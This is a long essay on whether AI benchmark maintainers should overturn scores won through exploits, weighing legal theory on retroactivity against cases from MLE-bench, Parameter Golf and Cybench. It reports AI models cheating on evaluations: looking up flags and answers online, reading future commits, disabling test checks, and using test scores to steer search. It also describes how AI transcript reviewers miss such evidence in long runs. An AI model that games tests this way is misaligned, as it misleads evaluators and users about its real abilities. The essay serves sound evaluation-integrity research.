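The first premise draws mainly on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued in *The Morality of Law* that law guides conduct by rules, and that nobody can obey a rule today that a legislature will write tomorrow. Fuller required rules to be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and required officials to apply them as announced. A benchmark maintainer who zeroes an earlier score under a rule written last week violates the requirement that rules be prospective.

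Even the law tolerates some retroactivity, though. Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* discusses the early US case Calder v. Bull, in which Justice Samuel Chase distinguished retroactive punishment, which the Constitution forbids, from other retroactive laws, which may be unwise but are allowed. Banning a company for using a loophole that no rule mentioned is a punishment, while lowering a score from 87% to 73% because a re-run produced 73% is not. The argument from notice is therefore strong against the ban and much weaker against the lower score.

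Participants can also know that a method is off limits even if no rule forbids it. BestPetting and OpenBlock both hid their stored answers, and people who expect others to accept their method have little reason to hide it. Defenders of the first premise can accept this, since the premise concerns what participants could have known, but they must then give up the simpler claim that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed.

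### Laws that repair earlier laws

Fuller thought that retroactive laws were sometimes indispensable to cure earlier mistakes. He imagined a state that declares marriages void unless the certificate carries an official stamp. The state's printing press then breaks down, and couples marry without stamps, often without having heard of the law. A later law that validates those marriages is retroactive, but it repairs a failure to make the first law known and possible to obey. *Sec 1752 Statutes Validating Invalid Contracts* describes similar laws that legislatures have passed to validate contracts that had been void because they lacked a stamp or were made on a Sunday.

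These laws gave people what they had expected. The closest parallel in evaluation is a correction that raises a score, such as giving credit to a customer service agent that followed the written policy when the answer key contradicted it. The exception less clearly covers taking a score away, but it plausibly does if the instructions already described the intended task and only the scorer was wrong. Under the seaborn bug report, the function had to handle missing data, so failing a repair that handled only some missing data enforces the original requirement. But CAISI had not told GPT-4o that it must use the named flaw, so failing the model's flooding attack enforces a requirement that CAISI wrote later.

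In 1958 Fuller and the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart debated a much graver case. In 1944 a German woman had reported her husband for insulting Hitler, then a crime, because she wanted to be rid of him, and a postwar court convicted her. Hart objected to pretending that the Nazi statutes had never been law. He argued that if the country wanted to punish her, it should pass an openly retroactive law and admit what it was sacrificing. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, read Hart as recommending such a law as the least objectionable solution. Teaching notes from Pomona College call this a misreading. Fuller also preferred a retroactive statute, because it would mark a clean break with the old regime and keep the clean-up separate from the courts' ordinary work.

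Nothing on a leaderboard compares with that case, but Hart's point about candour still applies. *Ex post facto law*, an article on the objections to retroactivity, ends by considering why people complain less about retroactive judicial decisions than about retroactive statutes. One likely reason is that judges usually present a decision as what the law meant all along. An evaluator can avoid complaints in the same way, by announcing that the rules always prohibited a method nobody had thought about. If the evaluator admits to changing the rule, the people who lose by it can at least argue about whether the change should apply to them.

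### Rules, standards and the spirit of a contest

Organisers often try to give notice by reserving the right to disqualify anything outside the spirit of the contest. Lawyers would call this a standard, because an official decides much of what it means after the event, whereas the content of a rule is mostly settled beforehand.

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in 2026 to find the best very small language model, used both a rule and a standard. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a copy of the contest's FAQ, gives the rule that the program and model together may take up at most 16,000,000 bytes, not 16,777,216, the other common reading of 16 megabytes. Contestants could check that they had met this limit before they entered. For outside computing power, the organisers set a standard, admitting that there was "no perfectly clean line" and reserving the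 right to disqualify runs "not in the spirit of the challenge".

A standard can cover exploits that nobody foresaw, and it makes it harder for contestants to keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. But under a standard, contestants know that they are running a risk without knowing which methods are risky. The same FAQ encouraged "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies", so someone with an odd method could reasonably think the organisers wanted it. The organisers did give some examples and invited questions before submission. Contestants could tune a model's settings over a series of runs, but they could not try thousands of random starting points and report the best one without saying so.

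The judges of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately unreadable computer programs, state the risk more openly. In the *29th International Obfuscated C Code Contest Official Guidelines* (2025), they invite people to exploit holes in the rules but warn them that they may be disqualified for it, so entrants who are disqualified have little reason to be surprised. Entrants should declare the trick and defend it, and they may also want to submit a second, conventional version in case the judges aren't persuaded. The judges may then close the hole for future contests.

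A rule that only requires entrants to respect the spirit of the contest gives fair notice against conduct that almost anyone would recognise as out of bounds, such as storing the answers in the program, but poor notice against a method the organisers are still undecided about.

### Effort spent in reliance

Parameter Golf soon had a method of that kind. The organisers scored each model by how many bits per byte it needed to encode unseen text, so lower was better. Some contestants added a cache, which stored short sequences from the part of the test already scored and used them to help predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Podracing* (newjordan, 2026) reported on 25 March 2026 that a cache had improved a model's score from 1.1202 to 1.0461. An organiser rejected the entry because it lacked training logs and seemed to break another rule, but called the caching idea "at least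 directionally legal" and encouraged newjordan to resubmit.

Two days later the organisers banned these caches, including in entries already submitted, according to Maio's *Return to the Competition*. Maio, a consultant who was paying for his own computing time, had just used a cache to get below 1.0 for the first time and had five dollars left in his account. Contestants also had possible jobs at stake, as The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that OpenAI might invite top performers to interviews.

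This is about as good a case of reliance as an entrant could hope for, but the organiser had asked to see the final code before giving a firm answer. He had also noticed that the cache calculated a probability only for the token that turned out to be correct, though he expected that fixing this would barely change the score. This flaw became a main reason for the ban. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, and a program that raises the probability of the right token without lowering the others gets a better score without making better predictions. If that is what the caches did, their scores had never been valid measurements of compression. The organisers could then say that they were applying the published metric and had not changed the rules. The argument protects results that were "valid under the published task definition", and people can disagree in good faith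 about which results those are.

Uncertainty also hurt entrants when no ruling came. Maio moved on to a technique that adjusts a small set of numbers during the test, and reached 0.7406. He held back a more aggressive version because he did not know at what point optimisation became memorising the test. Another contestant then questioned whether the technique was allowed. When Maio restricted it to learning from text that had already been scored, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

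Even where an entrant's reliance was reasonable, organisers don't have to compensate them by leaving a misleading result in first place. Maio put the cost of one run of entries at about $80 of computing time, and organisers can make up for a loss of that size with computing credits or a later deadline. A lost chance of a job interview is much harder to make up for.

Courts can correct the law while still protecting people who relied on the old version. In prospective overruling, a court announces a new rule for later cases but decides the present case under the old one. The leading American decision on the practice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Great Northern Ry. Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co.* (1932). Sunburst had paid a railway freight rates fixed by a Montana state board. Under an earlier ruling by Montana's supreme court, a shipper could recover the excess if the board later found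 a rate too high. The board did, and Sunburst sued. The Montana court decided that its earlier ruling was mistaken and said it would not follow that ruling in future, but it still let Sunburst win. The railway appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment, reasoning that if the old reading of the law had not violated the railway's rights, applying it once more could not violate them either.

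A maintainer who repairs a task and leaves the recorded scores alone is doing much the same thing. The decision supports allowing maintainers to do this but not requiring it, because the Court also left states free to apply a new reading to past transactions. The case also shows a drawback, since the railway persuaded the Montana court that the law was on its side and still had to pay. If companies gain nothing by exposing a rival's false score, they have less reason to look for one.

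The Supreme Court later turned against prospective overruling in its own cases. In Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation (1993), it held that once it applies a new reading of federal law to the parties before it, courts must apply that reading in every case still open, regardless of when the events took place. The rule does not reopen finished cases. By that test, a contest that has awarded its prizes is closed, but a leaderboard that customers still use to choose between models is closer to an open case.

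### Changing the rules after seeing the results

Once the results are in, an evaluator knows whom each possible rule would help. OpenAI, for example, maintains *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle contests. Agents built on OpenAI's models compete on it against agents built on Google's and Anthropic's. Even if OpenAI acts in good faith, a team that drops in the ranking because of a new rule can't easily tell whether the rule was fair.

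But evaluators who let the results stand also make that decision knowing the results, and it favours whoever gained from the flaw. A general policy, applied regardless of who gains, protects against bias better than a presumption in favour of the old scores.

MLE-bench's maintainers nearly had such a policy. They postponed all fixes "to avoid invalidating the leaderboard" and planned to release them together in a second version, with a column to tell the two sets of results apart. In *Fix champs-scalar-coupling to include test molecule structures*, jvpoulos (2025) showed that one task lacked data that the original Kaggle contestants had, and supplied a fix. A maintainer agreed that the fix seemed right but told teams entering the current version to carry on "as if this issue was not present", which meant every team would face the same defective task.

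This works well only if the repaired version arrives soon. Four of the flaws on the maintainers' public list leak test answers or make a perfect or near-perfect score trivial to get, and those four tasks make up 5.3% of the benchmark. Anyone preparing a new entry could find the leaks on the list and still earn credit for those tasks. The leaderboard had a column for known leakage, but the maintainers marked it only when a team admitted using a leak. In early 2026 the second and third entries were 1.33 points apart, the value of a single task.

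### What one ruling commits an evaluator to

Following precedent means deciding a case the same way as similar earlier cases. People often defend this because it makes decisions predictable. A paper from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, lists equal treatment of similar litigants as a separate benefit. An evaluator can provide either benefit without the other. If organisers announce that they will audit only teams that publish their code, their decisions are predictable, but they treat similar entries differently depending on whether the code is public. Organisers who strike out every entry that used a particular method, without warning, treat those entries equally but unpredictably.

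A ruling commits an evaluator to the reason behind it. If the same reason applies to a later case, the evaluator should reach the same result, point to a relevant difference, or admit that the first ruling was wrong. The Montana court admitted that its own earlier ruling was wrong, so respect for precedent still leaves room to correct mistakes.

A 2026 dispute over MLE-bench shows how hard this can be in practice. In February, hundredwz submitted a score of 62.66% for LoongFlow, an agent with public code (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). Another user, AtrixTang, objected that the agent graded each attempt against the real test answers and used the scores to steer its search. AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries and argued that disclosing the method did not make it valid. A third user pointed out that nobody could check entries with private code.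 The maintainer, joe-needham, replied that teams did not have to publish their code or full methods, and added LoongFlow to the main leaderboard.

The maintainers later moved LoongFlow and the top-scoring agent, Disarray, to a table of additional submissions. A critic then reviewed the published code and papers for every entry and argued on the project's issue tracker that other agents had done the same thing and kept their places.

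| Agent | Score | Evidence that it used test results | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.78% | Its own team reported it | Moved |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.44% | The team's public code ranked candidate solutions by test score, with a bonus for medals | Main |
| LoongFlow | 62.66% | Its public code used test scores to choose which attempts to build on | Moved |
| KAPSO | 50.67% | Its code and paper showed that it stopped once it had won a medal | Main |

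Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard had a complete public implementation. The critic complained that the maintainers had penalised teams for being open while assuming that the others had complied, which gave teams a reason to publish less.

Neither LoongFlow nor Disarray had much ground to complain about a lack of notice. The benchmark's original paper let agents check whether a submission was valid but specified that the checking tool "does not provide a score", a passage that a commenter quoted on a later entry, BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*. Withholding the score would have little point if agents could get it another way. The complaint about unequal treatment is much stronger.

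The maintainers might have been able to defend treating Famou-Agent differently. Its team said that it had used only separate validation data, and BenMyoung noted that the linked code was for the agent's first version, not the one in first place. Exempting KAPSO is harder to justify. The critic regarded stopping at a medal as much milder than using the test score to guide a search, but it can still raise an agent's success rate a lot. If each attempt has a chance *p* of winning a medal, an agent that makes up to *k* independent attempts and stops at the first medal succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 30% chance per attempt and five attempts, that comes to 83%. Real attempts by one agent are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but KAPSO still had help that a Kaggle contestant would not get.

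The maintainers could have treated the agents equally either by moving the other two or by bringing everyone back. The critic wanted a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and use of test results, partly because the entries already differed so much. By the critic's estimate, one had up to seven times the computing power of another. A single leaderboard would treat everyone alike, but it would also rank agents that had seen their test scores against agents that had not, which was what AtrixTang had originally objected to.

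Other teams were already treating the maintainers' tolerance as a precedent. When commenters asked BenMyoung for evidence for what would have been the top score, BenMyoung replied that the current leader and several others hadn't published any either. BenMyoung later withdrew the comparison and released some of the agent's code.

The maintainers eventually changed the process. They paused submissions in April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026). That May entry opens with a declaration that the agent received no signals from the test set. If every team has to make such a declaration, honest teams no longer lose out by volunteering information. A dishonest team can still make a false declaration, so the maintainers would also need a way to check.

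### Whose reliance counts when a model finds the exploit

In the disputes over MLE-bench and Parameter Golf, people had chosen the method, or at least built the software that used it. When a model finds a loophole by itself, its developer often has a weaker claim to keep the score. A company that didn't know its model would read future commits can't say it spent money believing this was allowed. It may have relied on the score afterwards, for instance in advertising, but that is a reason to correct the score quickly and let the company respond. A developer has a stronger claim if it designed the agent around something the evaluator had expressly permitted, such as searching the web.

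Customers who chose a product by its score also relied on that score, but they needed it to be accurate. Keeping a false score on the leaderboard doesn't help them, and it misleads the next customer. A correction that gives both the old and new scores serves them better.

No entrant or organiser in these disputes argued that a model was itself owed anything. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the closest case to a model relying on a score. Most contestants used AI agents to help with their entries, and when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing it. The agents had treated a high score as a sign that the method was acceptable, much as a human contestant might. Their users lost time and computing credits on the wasted work, so any claim to compensation would belong to those users.

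## The case for overturning results

Letting an exploited score stand protects whoever earned it but harms other people. Readers go on believing something false about the model, competitors rank lower than they should, and future entrants learn that exploits are rewarded. These harms give separate arguments for overturning the score, based on accuracy, fairness and deterrence. An evaluator can accept one argument and reject the others, and they sometimes support different corrections.

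### Accuracy

People use published scores as evidence of what a model can do. An evaluator who knows that a score is poor evidence but continues to publish it unchanged misleads them, even if the original mistake was innocent.

This argument applies even if nobody did anything wrong, and equally to scores that are too low. It allows the old number to stay if a clear warning appears beside it, since that also stops readers from being misled.

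Cheating can inflate scores by enough to matter. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. One objection to overturning results is that every benchmark contains some errors and most are too small to matter. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's old Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% succeeded by looking up newer code and 0.2% by disabling checks in the tests. Errors of that size will rarely change anyone's decision, but these figures are lower bounds.

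The errors may also grow as models improve. NIST describes an experiment in which a team from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon adapted well-known benchmarks so that no model could solve the tasks honestly. Some leading models cheated in more than half of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If the same is true of ordinary tasks, uncorrected scores will exaggerate the progress from one generation of models to the next.

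A stronger objection is that the replacement score may be no more accurate than the original. Scoring Claude Opus 4.8 Max's lookups as zero would have given it a score much further from its re-run result than the inflated score was. Accuracy is therefore a reason to replace a score only if the new one is likely to be closer to the truth. Otherwise the evaluator should publish a range, or withdraw the score and explain why.

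### Fairness

A ranking compares systems on the same task. If one system did the task as intended and another scored higher by exploiting a flaw, leaving both scores in place penalises the first for doing what the evaluator wanted, as NIST points out.

CAISI's Cybench runs show that a loophole can affect models unevenly. Hamin and Edelman found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer from the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. They found none among the other models tested, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The number of attempts varied between models, so this doesn't show that the others never would, but the known errors all favoured OpenAI.

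An exploit can make scores inaccurate without making them unfair. If a loophole added ten points to every model's score, all the scores would be wrong but the ranking would stay the same. If a developer tests a single model privately, an exploit can mislead the developer without disadvantaging a competitor.

Letting a result stand because the loophole was open to everybody makes sense in a capture-the-flag contest, where finding an overlooked route is usually part of the game. That argument is much weaker when the instructions made the intended task reasonably clear, because the entrants who understood them best then lose. CAISI warns that if models differ in how readily they ignore or exploit ambiguous rules, a benchmark may measure that difference as well as ability.

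A fair comparison doesn't depend on why some models avoided the loophole. They may have been worse at searching the web, in which case they deserve no credit for avoiding it. But if the benchmark is supposed to rank models by their ability to break into systems, they still shouldn't lose their places to models that looked up the flag.

The exploiter can also complain of unfairness, especially if it had no notice of the rule, as Fuller's argument would suggest. This is a reason not to punish the exploiter, but it doesn't give the exploiter a claim to a competitor's place.

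### Deterrence

If entrants expect to lose whatever they gain from an exploit, they have less reason to look for one. This works only if they know the policy before they act, care about the gains and losses, and face a real chance of being caught.

A small model shows how large that chance must be. Suppose an exploit is worth *G* to an entrant and honest work is worth *H*. The evaluator detects the exploit with probability *p*. A detected exploiter loses the whole gain and suffers an extra penalty *F*, such as a temporary ban. The exploit pays when

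(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *H*

so the evaluator can deter it only if *p* is greater than (*G* − *H*)/(*G* + *F*). If *G* is 10 and *H* is 7, detection must exceed 30% when there is no extra penalty and 20% when the penalty is 5.

Even those rates may be hard to reach. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) argues that entrants in machine-learning contests will keep tuning their programs to the rules by trial and error, without solving the underlying problem, as long as the host can't reliably distinguish this from real innovation. Telling them apart is difficult because reviewing thousands of submissions by hand is expensive. CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and recommends using AI tools to help read the transcripts.

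Suppose instead that the evaluator only repairs the task for the future. The exploiter keeps *G* even if the exploit is detected, so without a separate penalty, the exploit is worthwhile whenever *G* exceeds *H*. Better detection gets the task repaired sooner, which limits how many people can exploit it, but it doesn't deter someone who needs to exploit it only once.

Late corrections have a similar problem, because a company may have won customers with a false score long before the evaluator lowers it. If the exploiter keeps a share *k* of the gain after the correction, the probability of detection must exceed (*G* − *H*)/((1 − *k*)*G* + *F*) to deter exploitation.

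| Share of the gain kept after detection | Detection needed, no penalty | Detection needed, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| Half | 60% | 30% |
| All, as when only the task is repaired | No rate is enough | 60% |

SPEC added its warning to xFusion's result about nine months after the score became public. A correction that late might deter very little by itself.

Deterrence also conflicts with accuracy. In the deterrence model, a detected exploiter gets nothing, but an evaluator who re-runs the AI model on a repaired task gives it the score it could have earned honestly. The exploiter then receives *G* if undetected and *H* if caught, so without a penalty, exploiting gives a higher expected score than honest work unless detection is certain. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must exceed 37.5% to deter exploitation, compared with 20% if the evaluator imposes the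 same penalty and also zeroes the entry. Evaluators can keep scores accurate by publishing the re-run score and imposing any penalty separately, such as making the entrant ineligible for a prize.

Overturning scores can also encourage people to report flaws. An honest entrant who reports a rival's exploit may move up the ranking, but if evaluators only repair the task for future use, the rival keeps its place. However, overturning scores can discourage a developer from reporting that its own model used a loophole. With a penalty of 5 and a detection rate of 20%, staying silent is worth 7 on average. If confessing leads to a score of zero, the developer does better by staying silent. If it leads to a re-run without a penalty, the developer also gets 7 and loses nothing by confessing. Evaluators who want such reports should let developers keep the score from the re-run.

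All of this concerns the people who build systems and enter them in evaluations. A model in the middle of an attempt has no reason to care about a future correction unless its training or instructions have made it care. The newsletter article *To Train or To Game* discusses a benchmark on which AI agents try to improve other models through training. The benchmark's makers reset a run to a base score if they find contamination or a substituted model. The article calls this "an after-the-fact correction" and points out that the agents' easiest path to improvement is often illegitimate.

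### Lessons from changes in tax law

The idea that people behave better when they expect the law to change comes from legal economics. In *Legal Transitions*, Graetz (1977) examined what should happen to existing investments when Congress changes the tax code. Congress often "grandfathers" them, exempting them from the new rule. Suppose an investor buys a bond because its interest is tax-free, and Congress then abolishes the exemption. If the bond is grandfathered, its interest stays tax-free. Otherwise, the investor keeps past tax savings but pays tax on future interest, and the bond loses value.

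In *Retroactivity Revisited* (1985), Graetz restated his objections to grandfathering. He considered the argument from expectations circular, since investors expect protection largely because Congress has usually provided it. He also objected that grandfathering often rewards taxpayers who took extremely aggressive positions. He accepted that a reform might cause losses large enough to justify some relief, but often preferred to delay the new rule or phase it in.

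An evaluator who lets a score won by exploiting a flawed task stand is grandfathering it. Lowering that score on a current leaderboard resembles taxing the future interest on an existing bond, since the developer loses the score's future value but keeps the money from any sales it has already made. Demanding the return of old prize money is more retroactive and would need more justification than Graetz's argument provides.

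Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to all legal changes. He compared the risk of a new law to ordinary business risk, for which governments don't normally compensate investors. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) gives the example that if the government pays for flood damage, people build too much in places that flood. Likewise, if manufacturers expect compensation when the government bans a dangerous product, they will invest too much in making it.

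Kaplow argues that applying a new rule to past conduct is sometimes efficient. If a product was always harmful but the regulator didn't know, making the manufacturer pay for earlier harm gives other manufacturers a reason to investigate their own products. If the product became harmful only because circumstances changed, the same policy would discourage production that was harmless at the time.

This distinction is useful for benchmarks. The future commits in SWE-bench's containers were a flaw from the beginning, so developers who expected a correction would have had a reason to check their models' transcripts. But if someone posts a benchmark's answers online in March, runs from January could not have used them, so the leak gives the evaluator no reason to overturn those runs.

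Kaplow's argument requires that people know the policy in advance and that officials apply it consistently. A surprise reversal can't influence someone who has already entered, although it may influence later entrants if they expect the evaluator to do it again. Much of the analysis also assumes that the new rule is good. If evaluators often mistake legitimate solutions for exploits, fear of reversal will discourage good work. Kaplow treats gains and losses alike, which implies that an evaluator who takes back undeserved points should also restore points wrongly denied.

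### Objections from the tax debate

In *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, Logue (1996) argues that the government must pay more for incentives when people doubt its promises. If Congress withdraws a tax credit from people who have already made the investment it was meant to encourage, others will demand a larger credit next time. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing the whole credit will need a promise of $125 to match a certain $100. Logue calls the extra amount a default premium and recommends guaranteed grandfathering for such incentives.

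Contest organisers can face the same cost if they encourage inventive methods and later disqualify people for using them, because they may need bigger prizes to attract entrants again. Kaplow replies that we should measure whether people do the right amount of the subsidised activity, not the size of the subsidy, and that people should do less of the activity if there is a real chance that it will turn out to be a mistake.

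Logue's objection gives exploits little protection, however, because he makes an exception for obvious drafting errors. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax deduction for estates that sold company shares to an employee ownership plan. Congress wanted to encourage business owners' heirs to sell to the employees, but it forgot to require that the dead person had owned the shares. Executors began buying shares on the market and reselling them to the plans. One estate lost $631,000 on a two-day trade of this kind but saved about $2.5 million in tax.

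Congress had expected the deduction to cost about $300 million over five years, but later estimates reached $7 billion. In December 1987, Congress added the missing condition and applied it to earlier sales. The Supreme Court upheld this retroactive change in 1994. Logue thinks the correction was justified because Congress acted quickly and there was strong evidence that it had never intended the deduction to work that way. He would not allow retroactive correction if tax officials had previously endorsed the taxpayers' reading. An evaluator who follows this approach could overturn a score won through an obvious mistake in the scorer, but should hesitate if an organiser had told the entrant that the method was allowed.

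Other critics question whether a single policy can work. Doran (2007), in *Legislative Compromise and Tax Transition Policy*, objects that both sides of the debate separate a legal change from its treatment of past conduct, and emphasises the role of compromise. Similarly, a maintainer might have to promise companies that their old scores will stand to get them to accept a stricter benchmark. That could be a reasonable bargain if the benchmark would otherwise not be fixed, provided the old scores carry a warning.

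*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2007) shows that grandfathering can be desirable because adapting to a new rule is costly and past compliance already provides part of the benefit. For instance, if an entrant has already blocked most leaks, making it repeat an expensive run to block one more may achieve very little.

According to Kaplow, *Tax Transitions and the Protection Racket* (Ramseyer and Nakazato, 1989) argues that guaranteed relief would reduce lobbying over repeals. Kaplow responds that it would also make special privileges more valuable, and so increase lobbying to obtain them. If maintainers are willing to reopen old scores, companies will probably spend time attacking their rivals' results. Some of those complaints will expose real flaws, but maintainers will have to investigate all of them.

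### A leaderboard as a game

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a related problem, in which developers train their models specifically to do well on a benchmark. It models this as a Stackelberg game, where the benchmark designer first commits to a way of evaluating models and the developers respond by choosing how much effort to put into benchmark-specific training.

In this model, a developer's reward depends only on rank. More capable models score higher for the same effort, and extra training brings diminishing gains. Catching up also never gets easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. Chen and colleagues found these patterns when they trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on benchmarks such as Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, using size as a stand-in for capability.

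They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice, and prove that any such equilibrium must rank the models by capability, apart from ties. The developer of the weakest model therefore gains nothing from benchmark-specific training and stops. The developer of the next weakest no longer needs to defend its place, so it stops too, and so on up the ranking. But if nobody is training for the benchmark, overtaking the model just above may be cheap. Whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the cost, no equilibrium exists, and some developer always has a reason to change its choice.

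According to the abstract, current benchmarks create games with no equilibrium, but the theorem depends on this comparison of reward and cost. The condition is plausible when scores are close. On Chen and colleagues' fitted curves for Winogrande, 18 extra training steps were enough to change one model's ranking.

The proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Further training then has little effect. After 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would need at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. That number is extrapolated from fitted curves, so its exact value means little, but the increase is very large. Under the model's assumptions, enough shared training restores an equilibrium in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the ranking reflects capability.

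The paper does not model detection, penalties or corrections to old scores, so it is not direct evidence that overturning results works. But the designer's first move could include announcing a policy of overturning them. Suppose a developer values gaining a place at 10 and the effort required at 7. Without corrections, overtaking is worthwhile. If the evaluator takes the place back with probability *p* and adds a penalty *F*, the expected reward is 10(1 − *p*) − *pF*. Overtaking then stops being worthwhile at the same detection thresholds as before, 30% with no penalty and 20% with a penalty of 5. A correction that developers did not expect would not change their original choices.

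*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the same framework to reinforcement learning. The designer first commits to a reward, and reward hacking is how the model responds when that reward is badly specified. On either account, the most reliable remedy is to design the task carefully before anyone responds to it.

Taking results back may not be practical for training aimed at a benchmark, because such training raises the whole score. Unlike copying an answer, it doesn't produce a particular false pass that evaluators could remove. Evaluators could instead re-test every old entry with tune-before-test, which would correct the ranking without accusing anyone. But they would need permission to train each model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes extra computing resources. It may also make a model's general ability harder to distinguish from its ability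 to adapt to the test.

The simplified model leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors, both of which are common on real leaderboards. Evaluators could still use it to decide where to concentrate checks. In the model, developers have the strongest incentive to exploit flawed tasks near the top of the leaderboard when nearly all the reward goes to first place, and near tenth place when the reward depends on reaching the top ten.

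### Who might lose unfairly

The threat of reversal may discourage legitimate but unexpected solutions, and adding a penalty to deter exploits makes this problem worse. Suppose an entrant can earn 7 with a conventional method or 9 with an unusual one that the evaluator might mistake for an exploit. If a reversal only reduces the score to zero, the unusual method is worth trying when the chance of a wrongful reversal is below 22%. If a reversal also carries a penalty of 5, that chance must be below 14%.

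Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the value of working honestly. If the evaluator wrongly overturns 10% of honest entries and imposes the penalty of 5, honest work is worth 5.8 instead of 7. The evaluator must then detect 28% of exploits to deter them, up from 20%.

Evaluators can limit this problem by letting entrants declare an unusual method in advance, as the IOCCC does, and by reserving extra penalties for people who hide a method or break a clear rule. They can't eliminate it, because an entrant may not know that a method is unusual enough to need declaring. The remaining problem matters most in contests meant to find new methods.

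Penalties may also fall on people who didn't know about the exploit. Kaplow's argument covers some of them, because it doesn't require a manufacturer to know that its product is harmful. A developer that only suspects its model might use a loophole can read the transcripts before submitting a score, and the risk of losing that score gives it a reason to. But Dell and HPE could do much less about a hidden optimisation in Intel's compiler. Punishing them would have deterred little unless it made them demand more information from Intel.

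Kaplow also relies partly on large companies with many shareholders being able to absorb losses. A contestant paying for computing time out of a small personal budget is much less able to do so. For entrants who exploited a flaw unknowingly, the best policy is usually to correct the score without a penalty and offer a free or subsidised re-run where possible. They still lose the false score, but accuracy and fairness to competitors justify that loss even when deterrence doesn't.

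The hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator may correct only the entries someone chose to inspect. Suppose two models both have a true score of 60% and reach 70% through the same loophole. If the evaluator checks and corrects only one of them, that model's score becomes accurate, but the ranking becomes less accurate because it now shows a ten-point difference that doesn't exist.

Selective checks can also deter exploits only among teams that publish their code. Assume again that an exploit is worth 10, honest work 7 and the penalty 5. If teams with public code face a 50% chance of detection, an exploit has an expected value of 2.5 for them. If teams with private code face a 5% chance, its expected value is 9.25, which is more than honest work. This gives anyone planning an exploit a reason to keep their code private, much like the incentive that critics complained about on MLE-bench.

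An evaluator who can't inspect every entry can choose entries at random and require every entrant to supply transcripts. If a check catches 80% of exploits, the evaluator must inspect more than a quarter of entries to reach the 20% detection rate needed with a penalty of 5. Random checks give every team the same chance of being inspected, but they leave some false scores in place. When a check reveals a loophole that other entries could have used, the evaluator should check all of those entries for it, or at least mark which scores nobody has checked.

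## How much proof an evaluator needs

To overturn a pass, an evaluator has to establish that the model used an exploit and that the pass depended on it. The second part is easy to overlook. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, they found signs of it in 37.1% of the passes, while an earlier audit of Cybench had found 3.4%. Part of the gap arises because they flagged any web search that named the challenge or its contest. A model that searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then solved the challenge on its own would be among the 37.1%, though its pass is good evidence of skill.

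### What each kind of evidence misses

Reading transcripts is the most direct method, but it is slow. The 1,518 attempts in that study produced about 168,000 messages. Most evaluators therefore have an AI model read the transcripts first.

AI reviewers can miss evidence in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer and inspected several hundred transcripts themselves. They found that it overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a single search for the flag file around step 200. They added a program that looks for suspicious commands and search terms, but it marked too much as suspicious, because a command that reads a flag may be part of a legitimate attack on the target. The AI reviewer then rechecked each case where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled whatever remained.

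Accuracy also depends on how blatant the exploits are and how clear the task is. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested seven AI judges on 308 programming submissions. On the 290 with clear tasks, five of the seven judges made at most one mistake. The other 18 came from problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and every judge made three or four mistakes on them. The researchers concede that nearly all of GPT-5's "mistakes" on these were defensible. The results on clear tasks may slightly overstate the judges' accuracy, because people reviewed mainly the submissions that an automatic check had flagged. An exploit that fooled every check would usually have counted as honest work.

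*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much worse results on 517 synthetic transcripts designed to be subtle. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set. Newer models may do better. Evaluators with several attempts at the same task could still try showing them to the reviewer together.

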